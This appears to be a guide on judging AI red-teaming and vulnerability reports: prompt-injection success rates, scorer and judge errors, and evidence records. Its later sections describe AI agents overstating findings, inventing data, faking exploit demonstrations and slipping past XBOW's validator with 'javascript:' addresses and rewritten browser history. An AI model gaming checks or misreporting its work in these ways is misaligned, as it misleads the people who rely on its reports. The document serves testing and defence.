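The bound covers only the attack the tester repeated, and a real attacker will change the wording when it stops working. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks with malicious instructions hidden in pages. The original instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts and revised the instructions after failures, the attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five. Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase for GPT-5.5, since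 64 independent attempts at its original 0.49% rate would succeed on about 27% of tasks. Willison (2026) likewise argued that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts in one test didn't guarantee safety against someone with a better method.

How much retesting a fix needs depends on where the client made it. If the programmers add an ownership check to the shop's order lookup, the server will refuse B's request for A's order whatever the model writes. In that case, reading the code and finding a few refused lookups in the log is better evidence than hundreds of refusals in the chat. A fix needs many trials mainly when the only defence is the model's behaviour.

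### When attempts are not independent

The calculations above assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one doesn't affect another. Published results show that these assumptions can be far from true.

Anthropic tests how well its own and other companies' models resist prompt injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for GPT-5.6 Sol, against which a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. The formula would predict 38% for 15 attempts. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100, where the formula would predict 99%.

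This is probably because the rates are averages over scenarios that differ in difficulty. If an attack works 47% of the time in one scenario and never works in nine others, its average success rate is 4.7%, but even a million attempts in each scenario would break only one of the ten. Testers who try an attack in several scenarios should therefore report a separate rate for each.

Repeated attempts in one scenario usually fit the formula better. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a small model with 1.5 billion parameters obeyed injected instructions about half the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 99.9% chance of including a success, and the researchers estimated 93.6% for an attacker who resends one prompt. The wording made a much bigger difference. One version succeeded 50% of the time, while another that the researchers had ranked as stronger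 succeeded only 4% of the time. A measured rate therefore applies only to the wording tested, and a small change to the prompt can make it useless as a prediction.

Testers can also accidentally make attempts dependent on each other. In a long conversation, the model's earlier refusals remain in its input and can make another refusal more likely. A memory feature can carry information into a new conversation, and a cache may return the same stored answer 20 times, which counts as only one run. The tester should start a new conversation for each attempt, turn off memory, record the model version and check that the replies aren't all identical.

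### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the attack is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This rule probably exists to make triage practical. A reviewer who tries a 50% attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If the attack works 2% of the time, the reviewer would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work.

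OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number of runs, which matters because chance has a large effect on short tests. If a reviewer makes 20 attempts and requires ten successes, an attack with a true rate of 40% will pass about 24% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will fail about 13% of the time. The earlier result of 15 out of 20 supports a true rate above 50%, because its interval starts at 53%. With 11 successes, the observed rate would be 55%, but the interval would run from 34% to 74%.

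A much rarer failure can still do serious harm when attempts take little effort. If a scammer emails hidden instructions to 10,000 people whose assistants obey 1% of the time, about 100 people become victims. The attack falls far below OpenAI's threshold, but the scammer doesn't need it to work on any particular person. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attackers could try repeatedly. Even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed at least once on 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours tested, and two models failed on all 37.

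A rare failure also matters if nobody can undo it, such as when an agent leaks a password or pays a stranger. It matters less if each attempt requires the victim to click again, or if failed attempts would alert someone. A report on a rare failure should therefore state what each attempt requires and how many attempts an attacker could make before anyone noticed.

The 50% requirement applies only to agent hijacking. OpenAI directs reports of access beyond a user's permissions to its security bounty. This separation matters because a fault like the one that mixed up ChatGPT users' data in 2023 would never have met the 50% requirement. The safety programme may also consider flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have specific fixes.

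### When two success rates can be compared

Clients often compare attack success rates to learn whether a fix helped or which of two products is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They require the rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and each test to measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

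One of their examples concerns two ways of getting Llama 2 13B to comply with harmful requests. An earlier study reported that its own method, generation exploitation, succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. But the researchers generated only one answer to each request for GCG. For their own method, they generated 392 answers to each request, eight with each of 49 combinations of settings, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one.

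If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% may therefore come largely from the difference in the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such a comparison to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak and generating 50 answers to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, with about 50 attempts per request. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the jailbreak may have added very little.

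The same mistake could make a bad fix look good. Suppose a tester reports that an attack succeeds within ten attempts 75% of the time, then retests the repaired assistant with single attempts and gets 25%. If attempts are independent, a 75% chance within ten corresponds to only 13% for one, so each attempt is now almost twice as likely to succeed as before the repair.

The argument by Chouldechova and colleagues applies when a report claims that one rate is higher than another. The tester then needs to use the same scenarios, number of attempts, settings and definition of success to measure both rates. Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to red teaming that only looks for examples of failures. A single confirmed leak between two customers is worth fixing without a comparison.

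### Deciding what counts as a success

A tester can read every reply from 20 attempts, but a scanner that sends thousands of prompts needs an automated scorer. The scorer may be a simple rule, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) or a language model acting as a judge.

For many security findings, the scorer can check for an exact event. *ACEA* (2026), a system that pits attacking and defending models against each other, lets users declare evidence markers in advance. If a marker appears, the system uses it to decide the outcome without a model judge, and saves it so that people can check the result later. The competition for AI agents used one judge to assess the agent's visible reply and another to verify that the agent had executed the harmful action.

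*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* counted an attack as successful if the model output the injected tool call with the attacker's text in it. This rule is precise, but it counts requested actions even if they were never carried out. For the attack on another customer's delivery address, the scorer should check the order and count a success only if the address has changed.

Some claims have no such record. Whether a reply gives useful instructions for a crime is a question of judgment, and simple scorers often get it wrong. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a testing program that reported many successful jailbreaks. When they read the replies, most were refusals that the scorer had counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase.

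### How many flagged successes are genuine

Noumi and colleagues use a standard piece of probability to explain why this happens. Three quantities matter:

- π, the prevalence, is the share of all attempts that genuinely succeed.
- η, the sensitivity, is the share of genuine successes that the scorer flags.
- φ, the false-positive rate, is the share of failed attempts that the scorer flags by mistake.

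Genuine successes that the scorer flags make up a share πη of all attempts. Failed attempts make up a share 1 − π, and the scorer flags a share φ of those, so false alarms make up (1 − π)φ. The share of flagged attempts that are genuine is called the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Noumi and colleagues assume that 5% of attempts succeed and that the scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. Out of 1,000 attempts, the scorer would flag 45 of the 50 successes and 285 of the 950 failures. Only 45 of the 330 flagged attempts, or about 14%, would be actual successes.

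A careless report would give the attack success rate as 33%, more than six times the true rate of 5%. The scorer detects nearly all the real successes, but failures are so common that even a moderate error rate produces more false positives than real successes. The same problem affects AI agents that search for software vulnerabilities, since most places they look contain none.

This also explains why Chouldechova and colleagues warn against relying on a judge's overall accuracy. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% would produce the higher figure, while 76% and 16% would produce the lower. The client would see a difference in safety that comes only from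 scoring errors.

### Adding a second judge

A second judge can look at everything the scorer flags and discard some of the false alarms. Noumi and colleagues assume one with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If its mistakes are independent of the scorer's, the probabilities multiply:

PPV = πη₁η₂ / (πη₁η₂ + (1 − π)φ₁φ₂)

The result is about 57%, but most of the benefit disappears if the judge tends to repeat the scorer's mistakes. The table also includes an example of a judge that copies the scorer's verdict 60% of the time and otherwise decides independently.

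| Stage | Genuine successes left, of 50 | False alarms left | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Plus an independent judge | 38 | 29 | 57% |
| Plus a judge that copies the scorer 60% of the time | 42 | 182 | 19% |
| Plus a judge that always agrees with the scorer | 45 | 285 | 14% |

All these figures, including the 14% and 57%, are calculated from assumed values, not measured on a real product, and Noumi and colleagues label their charts as model predictions. Adding the independent judge also increases the number of genuine successes missed, from five of 50 with the scorer alone to 12 of 50 with both stages.

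Measurements suggest that independent judges are hard to find. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one statement follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

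*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when ten model judges chose the better of several answers, their combined verdict was worth about as much as that of 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors. Those tasks weren't security tests, but Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested judges of attack success in *When Scanners Lie*. A majority vote of three judges was 88.1% accurate, slightly worse than the best judge alone at 89.3%.

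Asking one judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if a judge called it harmful ten times out of ten. This lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. They conclude that single verdicts overstate success, which is partly right, but the stricter rule can also discard real successes. A judge that recognizes a real success 90% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The drop vanished when they set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes its verdicts consistent but not necessarily correct.

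Noumi and colleagues recommend that the second judge come from another provider or use a different kind of evidence. Given Kohli's results, the kind of evidence probably matters more. A keyword scorer and a model judge both assess the same reply, so if it falsely claims that the address has changed, both can record the change as real. A search of the order system shows whether the address actually changed. Anyone who has to use a model judge should clearly mark the reply as material to assess, because it may contain instructions aimed at the judge.

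### Attempts that nobody can score

Some attempts produce nothing a scorer can assess. The connection may fail, the model's provider may block the reply, or the reply may break off halfway. Noumi and colleagues report that many testing programs record such attempts as failed attacks without flagging them, and they confirmed this in their evaluation of PyRIT, a widely used red-teaming tool from Microsoft.

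This makes the product look safer than it is, especially if successful attacks are more likely than failed ones to be unscoreable. Noumi and colleagues expect this because a provider's filter is most likely to block a reply that contains something harmful. Let u₁ be the share of genuine successes that are unscoreable and u₀ the share of failures that are. The scorer's effective sensitivity then falls from η to η(1 − u₁), and its false-positive rate falls from φ to φ(1 − u₀). If filters block 40% of genuine successes and 5% of failures, a sensitivity of 90% drops to 54%, and the blocked successes may well be the most harmful ones.

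A report should count unscoreable attempts separately, because leaving them out of the total doesn't remove the bias they introduce. Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts, of which 16 succeed, 144 fail and 40 are unscoreable. Counting the 40 as failures gives a success rate of 8%, leaving them out gives 10%, and counting them as successes gives 28%. The report should give the three counts and say that the observed rate lies between 8% and 28%. Someone can then read the unscoreable records to narrow the range.

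Whether a blocked reply counts as a failed attack depends on the claim. If the filter reliably stops the reply before any user sees it, an attack meant to display harmful text has failed. But an attack meant to make the agent send an email has succeeded if the agent sent it before the filter acted, so the tester needs to check for the email.

The same applies to errors in the judge. *ACEA* assigns cautious default scores when its software can't read the judge's verdict, so that a long test can keep running. These scores are not observations, so the report should give the number of results that depend on them.

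### Eight scorers, one set of replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined how success is defined in 76 papers on red teaming language models, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on an existing model to identify harm.

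The team then applied eight scorers from these papers to the same 2,080 replies from two attacks on two older Llama models. One researcher labelled the 1,040 replies to the GCG attack by hand and found 48 successes, or 4.6%, close to the prevalence Noumi and colleagues assumed. The last column of the table is calculated from the team's counts of misses and false alarms.

| Scorer | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms | Share of flagged replies that are genuine |
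|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no stated criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 10 | 12 | 76% |
| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 7 | 24 | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 83% |

The search for refusal phrases did much better than the 14% in the model calculation. Its sensitivity was 85%, close to the assumed 90%, but it wrongly counted only 2.7% of failures as successes, compared with the assumed 30%. Noumi and colleagues were considering newer models and scorers that look for signs of agreement, such as an affirmative opening. Because the result depends so much on the false-positive rate, testers should measure that rate on their own product before they quote a success rate.

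The choice of scorer could reverse a conclusion. By the human labels, GCG succeeded about equally often against Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%). With the HarmBench classifier, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, although the difference was not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. With OpenAI Moderation, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look more vulnerable. Many of OpenAI Moderation's false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

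Some disagreements come from different definitions of success. In one case, a model agreed to a request for bomb-making instructions and then gave a recipe for a sauce. A scorer that looks only for a refusal might count this as a success, but the person labelling the replies did not. The cutoff on a rating scale can also matter a lot. When a GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted, but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

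The human labels are also open to question because they came from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference rather than the truth. Erez and colleagues found similar disagreement in Garak, a popular scanner for language models. They compared its standard scorers with a judge based on Grok 4.1, and the two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories. Measured against a third model, the standard scorers were 72% accurate in those 22 categories and the Grok judge was 89% accurate. The standard scorers did better in four of the categories, however, so replacing every simple rule with a language model would have made some results worse.

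Testers can check a scorer by reading its verdicts alongside the replies. They should read every flagged reply that the report relies on and a random sample of the unflagged ones, since that is where any missed successes would be. The sample has to be fairly large. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the scorer leaves 670 replies unflagged. If a tester reads 60 of them and finds no successes, the retest bound on the rate of missed successes is still nearly 5%, or about 33 of the 670.

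## When an AI agent finds and writes up the vulnerability

AI agents now do much of the testing that people used to do, and they find many real vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of possible flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. On November 2, 2026, the count was 37,966 for the past year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects and knew of 629 that the projects had fixed.

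Some of these flaws are serious. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in billions of phones, cars and servers. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), he describes a flaw that an Anthropic researcher found in September with the company's scanner. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file. The bug report included a setup for reproducing the attack, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours.

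The 94.2% figure covers only the one-sixth of candidates that the firms had reviewed, and Anthropic prioritizes the most severe ones. It also includes bugs that had already been reported or that project maintainers are unlikely to fix. Another 3,225 findings went straight to maintainers without an outside check. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an article on Schneier's site about Anthropic's Mythos model, warns that nobody can tell whether the published examples are representative without knowing how many false alarms the unfiltered output contains.

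A client can't dismiss a report just because an AI agent wrote it. The client needs a way to check the agent's claims, perhaps more than with a good human tester. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten professionals with several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Eight of the ten people submitted only valid findings. Among the five agent setups that submitted anything, the share of valid findings ranged from 55% to 82%, although the best setup came second overall. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these agents.

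### Two models between the event and the report

Suppose the online shop has an AI agent test its assistant. The assistant replies that it has changed the address on another customer's order, and the agent writes, "Confirmed: any customer can redirect any order," but nobody has looked at the order. The agent's sentence is model narration based on the assistant's narration, so the word "confirmed" adds no evidence.

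*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an example from outside security. An agent had to check an item in an online list of artworks. It fetched the page but received only the opening words of the introduction. It still claimed that the item was number 17, that the article stated this directly, and that it had now verified everything.

An agent that runs commands to test its claims can still misread the results. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk about the security company XBOW's agents, Dolan-Gavitt shows an agent that seemed to have read the password file of the server it was attacking. Because of a quoting mistake in the command, it had instead read the password file on its own machine. The output looked right because Linux machines normally have such a file.

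Real attackers who use AI agents also get unreliable findings. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful. According to the report, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results carefully.

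Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. But the case shows that false findings don't come only from people who want a reward and don't care whether the flaw exists, since these operators had no use for an invented password. The same tool also produced real intrusions, so its past results were not a reliable guide to whether its next claim was true.

### Demonstrations that never reach the flaw

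An agent can write a program that only appears to attack something, so an attack program that seems to work may not be better evidence than a written claim. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software whose locations in the code were also known.

The agent received a description of the flaw, a concrete goal (such as getting the software to create a certain file), and a way to check for success. It wrote a program to attack the vulnerable software. The program had to finish without an error and print a success marker, which the instructions allowed only after the result had been checked. If the program failed, the agent got feedback and could try again, up to ten attempts in all.

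In most runs, the agent also received a likely path through the code, from where an attacker's input enters to a sensitive operation. In those runs, the program had to reach the end of that path as well. Afterwards, the researchers recorded which lines of code each apparently successful program had run and compared them with the flaw's known location.

Of 338 runs, 116 appeared to succeed, but only 65 of those produced a program that reached the flaw. The other 51, or 44% of the apparent successes, were false. Gezgin and colleagues examined these failures by hand and found several causes.

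| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Simulating the flaw | The program contained its own unsafe code for unpacking archives and attacked that, instead of the real archive software |
| Hard-coding the result | The program defined its own component to produce the expected outcome, and bypassed the vulnerable software |
| Checking badly | The program looked for a file that would prove the attack, but printed a success message even if the file was missing |
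| Using a feature normally | The program created the expected file through an ordinary function call, without any attack |
| Trying everything | The program called one function after another, with different inputs, in the hope of triggering the flaw |

Other failures began before the agent wrote any code, because the description was too general or the suggested path led to the wrong part of the software.

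The path requirement seems to have helped. Without it, 52 of 60 runs looked successful, and 30 of those (58%) were false. With it, 64 of 278 runs looked successful, and 21 of those (33%) were false. Summed across the three models, the number of vulnerabilities the agents really proved fell only from 22 to 21, while the number with only false successes fell from 30 to 10. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the agents had up to five runs per vulnerability with paths and only one without. The researchers also warn that the paths changed both the instructions and the test. The models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are now old, so current rates may differ.

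Even a program that reaches the flawed code may not have exploited it. The paper prints part of a log from what it calls a successful SQL injection, an attack in which someone's input alters a database query. There, the program builds a query itself, prints what the vulnerable query "would be" and reports success because that text contains the attack string. The lines don't show the query reaching a database, so some of the 65 may be false too.

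A client can catch many false demonstrations by running the same program against a version of the software that doesn't have the flaw. A program that attacks its own imitation of the software will still report success, because it never touches the real software. So will a program that only uses a normal feature. If no repaired version exists yet, the client can switch off the test server and run the program again. If the program still reports success, its report is not evidence that it attacked the server.

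### Asking the agent for evidence

XBOW has the agent supply evidence of a vulnerability in an agreed form, and an ordinary program, called a validator, checks it. XBOW stopped asking the model whether a vulnerability was real because real ones are rare, so most of the model's positive answers would be false alarms.

The most reliable validators use canaries. Before the test, XBOW plants a canary somewhere an attacker should not be able to read, such as a file on the server, a database or another user's private profile, and the agent has to retrieve it. For one type of flaw, XBOW puts the canary on an internal web server that only the target can reach. An agent retrieved such a canary through Apache Druid, a widely used database program, which proved that an outsider could make Druid fetch pages from its internal network.

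Where XBOW can't plant anything, the validator repeats the attack and looks for an effect. For SQL injection, the agent supplies two web requests, one meant to make the database wait one second and the other five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response time itself. The agent can adapt the requests to the target, for instance by encoding them unusually, but it doesn't control the measurement.

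For cross-site scripting, the agent submits a web address. The validator opens it in an automated browser and checks whether the page runs a command to display a particular message. The validator must also check that the command ran on the target's site. Agents bypassed this validator in three ways.

XBOW's programmers had forgotten to check what kind of address agents submitted. One agent submitted an address beginning with "javascript:", which tells the browser to run the code in the address. The message then appeared without involving the target's website.

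They had also turned off the browser's same-origin policy, which normally stops a page on one site from interfering with another. An agent exploited this by rewriting the browser's history, presumably to make a message from another page seem to come from the target.

The last trick involved a change XBOW had made to avoid missing real flaws. Some websites block pop-ups, so the validator also accepted the number 666 in the browser's log as evidence. An ordinary page may log that number for an unrelated reason.

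An agent that keeps working until the validator accepts its evidence will sometimes satisfy the validator without finding a flaw, even if it has no intention to deceive. Dolan-Gavitt considers canaries fairly resistant to this, but a canary doesn't show how the agent got it. For example, when XBOW left a product's default password unchanged, agents signed in as the administrator and collected the canaries.

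### False alarms and missed flaws

A stricter validator lets through fewer false alarms but also rejects more real flaws. In Dolan-Gavitt's example, an agent claims it can read any file on a server. A lenient validator accepts one web request that returns the server's password file. That file has a familiar format, so a page might contain similar text without exposing anything. A strict validator requires a script that takes any file name and returns the file's contents. The validator can then test the script on a file the agent has never seen, but a real flaw that exposes only one folder will fail the test.

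The talk's title promises zero false positives, but the slides describe the validators for some flaws in uncooperative targets as having "somewhat higher" false-positive rates. They also mention home storage products that deliberately let users read every file, so retrieving a canary proves access but not that anyone crossed a security boundary. Some flaws, such as a missing check on which customer owns an order, are hard to validate automatically. XBOW handles some of these by having a person plant canaries inside the application.

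The method finds real flaws on a large scale. By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities from a search of Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, and 22 of them already had CVE numbers. About 650 more were waiting to be reported, mostly because tracking down maintainers and sending reports was harder to automate than finding the flaws.

### An oracle that the agent cannot reach

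In *ULYSSES*, Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026) built a system on the same principle and measured how much worse the agent's own judgment would have been. Their checking program, called an effect oracle, runs on a different machine from the agent. It plants secrets in a web application and reports to the agent only whether the agent's evidence matches. It can confirm eight effects, including reading a file, changing a database record and running a command.

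To check whether a command ran, the oracle waits for a callback from the application. The agent might send that callback itself, so the researchers blocked its machine from reaching the listening program. Only the machine that hosts the application can connect, so any callback must come from there.

The researchers first used a set of small test programs and knew which ones were vulnerable. Two scanners supplied the candidates, about half of which were real. When the agents judged their own exploits, 42.2% of the successes they claimed were genuine with Ulysses's full design and 19.3% with a simpler agent. The agents' verdicts were therefore less reliable than the scanners' lists. Oke and colleagues give the oracle's precision as 100% "by construction", so that figure follows from the design and was not measured.

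Ulysses was also tested on 25 real web applications with published vulnerabilities. It produced a confirmed exploit for 10 of them when given a description of the flaw and the affected component, and for 4 without the description. The abstract also mentions four new proofs "never previously reported". These are exploits for known vulnerabilities that had no public exploit.

All 25 vulnerabilities were real, but Ulysses failed to prove 15 of them even with a description. A client should therefore not treat an agent's failure to produce an exploit as evidence that a reported flaw doesn't exist. In one of these applications, rConfig, the agent working without a description found the vulnerable code but was misled by a protective component that guarded only other parts of the program. Ulysses did exploit the flaw when given a scanner's findings.

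The oracle confirms that an effect occurred but not which flaw caused it. When the agent had a description or a scanner's findings, the researchers also required the agent's request to match the known vulnerability. An exploit can also leave the impact unclear. The published script for rConfig signs in as an administrator, so a client would want to know whether an ordinary user could read the same file.

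A script for a genuine exploit can still contain a bad check. One script printed in the paper counts any reply as a success unless it contains a particular error message. The attack was real, but the evidence for it is the connection the oracle received, not the script's success message.

The shop could automate its two-account test in the same way. The agent would write the messages, and an ordinary program would send them from account B and search the replies for the canary planted in account A's gift note. The agent must not be able to read account A or the program that planted the note, because it could copy the canary from either.

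### What invalid reports cost curl

The curl project has documented the problem of invalid reports more fully than most. It began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019, and people later started sending it flaws that AI models had made up. In slides about the problem, Stenberg estimated that 30% to 70% of submissions were affected, though he found the exact rate hard to assess. He noted that many of the reporters believed they had found a real flaw.

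The project's defences mostly failed. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

*Curl shutters bug bounty program to stop AI slop* reports that the curl team received a batch of seven submissions in January 2026 that took "a good while" to assess. Stenberg announced that month that the rewards would end. He said in a post quoted by LWN's *Stenberg* that the reports took a serious mental toll. In a notice that appears in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people too strong an incentive to make up problems. The bounty officially ended on January 31.

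By April, the invented reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were now confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and almost all involved AI.

Stenberg doesn't think the reports improved mainly because curl stopped paying rewards. When someone online asked what curl had changed, he answered under his user name, bagder, that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same improvement. That supports his view, since curl's decision about its own bounty can't explain better reports elsewhere.

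Most of the remaining errors are about whether a bug matters for security. The table compares a normal week of submissions, from Stenberg's email of April 11, 2026, with three AI-assisted reviews of curl's code. He describes the reviews in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), an email of June 12, 2026, and *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Source of the reports | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
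|---|---|---|
| One week of submissions, April | 7 | 1 |
| Anthropic's Mythos model, May | 5 | 1 |
| A Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

The Mythos report called all five of its vulnerabilities "confirmed", but three were behaviour that curl already documented and one was an ordinary bug. Of the 40 vulnerability claims that curl rejected in November, 36 described ordinary bugs, three described things that were not bugs, and one suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

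curl's confirmation rate of 11% in November looks hard to reconcile with the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group counts. The security firms' figure includes real bugs that a maintainer may consider outside the project's threat model. By a similar standard, 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, identified real problems in curl. The findings also differ in severity, since Anthropic's scanner itself had rated 44 of the 45 as low, and curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

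This improvement may not extend to reports about language-model features. Anyone can download curl, so an agent can test its attack on a copy before reporting it. Stenberg notes that AI-written reports now often include a good demonstration. An agent that attacks a company's chatbot from outside may see only the chatbot's replies, and even a better model can't inspect an order system it has no access to.

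Accurate reports also take up maintainers' time. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Since October 26, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where others can help assess them. Stenberg complains that the reports are still far too long, often running to hundreds of lines and explaining the same thing several times.

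## What the report contains and how a client checks it

The client usually wasn't there when the tester ran the attack, so the report has to let them check each claim without having to trust the tester's account or the model's output. A report can run to hundreds of lines, like the ones Stenberg complains about, and still lack the log entry needed to confirm whether the reported event happened.

### Why a screenshot is not enough

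A screenshot shows what one screen displayed at one moment. It leaves out earlier messages, such as the ones that led the assistant in Kang's case to imitate a terminal, and nothing in it connects it to the client's logs. It is also easy to fake because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser before taking the picture.

*Reporting and Communication*, a chapter of an unofficial online handbook on AI red teaming, objects to relying on a single screenshot because the model may respond differently next time. The chapter lists four core components of a finding: the exact prompt, the model and its settings, the success rate and the unedited output. But a tester could supply all four for a password that the model invents in 15 of 20 attempts, since the success rate measures only how often the model produces such text. The chapter separately recommends giving engineers the tool-call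 logs, which are far more likely to reveal that an output was invented.

Screenshots help a reader follow what happened. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, recommends taking them when an attack succeeds, in addition to recording the traffic. TrustedSec's *Level Up Your Reporting* advises testers to provide commands as text along with screenshots, and to crop out anything irrelevant. Cropping is fine if the report also includes the whole conversation, since messages that look irrelevant may explain the result.

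### The evidence record

An evidence record is everything the tester and client keep about one finding so that someone else can check it.

| Item | Why the client needs it |
|---|---|
| Scope and authorization: who allowed the test, on which systems and when | To confirm that the tester had permission, and to tell the test from a real attack in the logs |
| Feature and model version | Operators change models and prompts, so the attack may not work on the next version |
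| Settings: temperature, memory, available tools, account permissions | An attack from an administrator's account says little about ordinary users |
| Full conversation, with any files | An earlier message may have supplied the "secret" or asked for fiction |
| Raw requests and responses | The page may hide data that the server sent, or change how it looks |
| Tool and server logs | They can show what ran, whatever the model wrote |
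| Time of each attempt, with the time zone | To find the matching log entries |
| Identifiers: account, session, request number, canary | To connect entries in different logs to the same event |
| Trial counts: successes, failures and unscoreable attempts | To judge how often the attack works |
| Control runs | To see what happens without the attack |
| Impact shown | To know what harm the test demonstrated |
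| Impact only inferred | To know what harm is likely but untested |
| Limits: what nobody tested, and how the test system differed from the live one | To avoid reading too much into the result |

An outside tester can't fill in every row. A chatbot's users normally can't see its temperature or system prompt, so the accurate entry for each is "unknown". The client can often look up these settings if the tester gives the time and session number. *Reporting and Communication* therefore goes too far in calling a finding "effectively a hallucination" if engineers can't reproduce it because the tester didn't record the settings.

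Published guidance supports most of the table. OWASP's *AI security testing* calls for reproduction steps and observed success rates rather than a single pass or fail. It advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product, and to report which threats they did not test. It also recommends looking for an attack's effects in the systems where they occur, which is usually more effective than scanning the model's output. One of its examples falls short of this advice. For a prompt that requests John's phone number, it suggests searching the reply for any series of digits, which would also match an invented number.

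Japan AISI recommends saving every log that an automated tool can produce and sending manual attacks through a proxy that records them. Its list of what to report includes the date and time, the preconditions, the actual inputs and responses, why the tester judged the attack successful, and whether the operator noticed it.

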